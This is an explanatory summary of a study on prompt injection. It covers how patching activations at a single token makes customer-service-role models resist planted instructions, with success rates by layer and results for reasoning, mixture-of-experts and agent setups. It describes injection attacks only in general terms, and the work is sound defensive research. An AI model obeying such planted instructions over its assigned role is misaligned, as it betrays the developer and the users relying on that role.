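Models can also comply with an instruction someone has planted in their input, even if it conflicts with the role their developer assigned. This is called prompt injection. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies when changing the activations at a single token can prevent the model from complying.

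In the main experiment, the models played a customer-service assistant for a fictional company. Some inputs contained a planted instruction to abandon that role. The team took runs in which the model obeyed and replaced its state at the last prompt token, one layer at a time, with the average state from runs in which it resisted. At the best layer, this made ordinary dense models, which use the whole network for every token, resist in 77% to 92% of cases.

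In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, a classifier could detect planted instructions from the first layer, but patching had little effect through layer 18 and the most effect at layer 24. Most of the relevant signal seems to accumulate before layer 24. Replacing only that layer's attention output or only its feed-forward output worked in 21.4% of cases, while replacing its whole state worked in 90.5%.

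The number of dimensions involved depends on the test. Patching along the first principal component in Qwen3-4B worked in 33% of cases, while patching along the first eight worked in 81%. But principal components are the directions along which activations vary most, and these may not be the ones that affect behaviour most. In a separate test on 40 inputs, moving the activation along a single direction from obedient to resistant runs, by twice the usual gap, worked in 92.5% of cases, compared with 95% for replacing the whole state.

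Patching one token gave much weaker control over the same Qwen3-4B model when it reasoned before answering, with a peak of 21%. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the peak was 6%, compared with 4% for a random change of the same size. When Mistral-7B was tested as an agent that uses tools over several steps, patching one token did no better than a random change at any layer. In one example, the rate was 28% for patching and 31% for the random change.

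The reasoning result is the most informative because it comes from comparing the same model with and without reasoning. Wen and colleagues suggest that the commitment to comply is spread over the tokens the model writes. The mixture-of-experts comparison is less clear because the models also differ in other ways.

A poor choice of replacement state can also make control look weaker than it is. When the team hid instructions in retrieved text about 300 different topics, patching with the average state from resistant runs worked in 43.3% of cases, no better than a random change. In a smaller set of these inputs, patching with an average from simpler, direct attacks worked in 95.5% of cases. The average from varied topics probably captured too much about the topics and too little about the difference between resisting and obeying the instructions. The weak results for agents could have the same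 cause.

Marbut and colleagues showed that steering along a single direction can still have a large effect in mixture-of-experts models when applied at every token. Kompella and Mahajan likewise restored many refusals in Sarvam-30B by reapplying a harm signal at each token. Failing to control a model by intervening at one token position is therefore weak evidence that no direction controls it.
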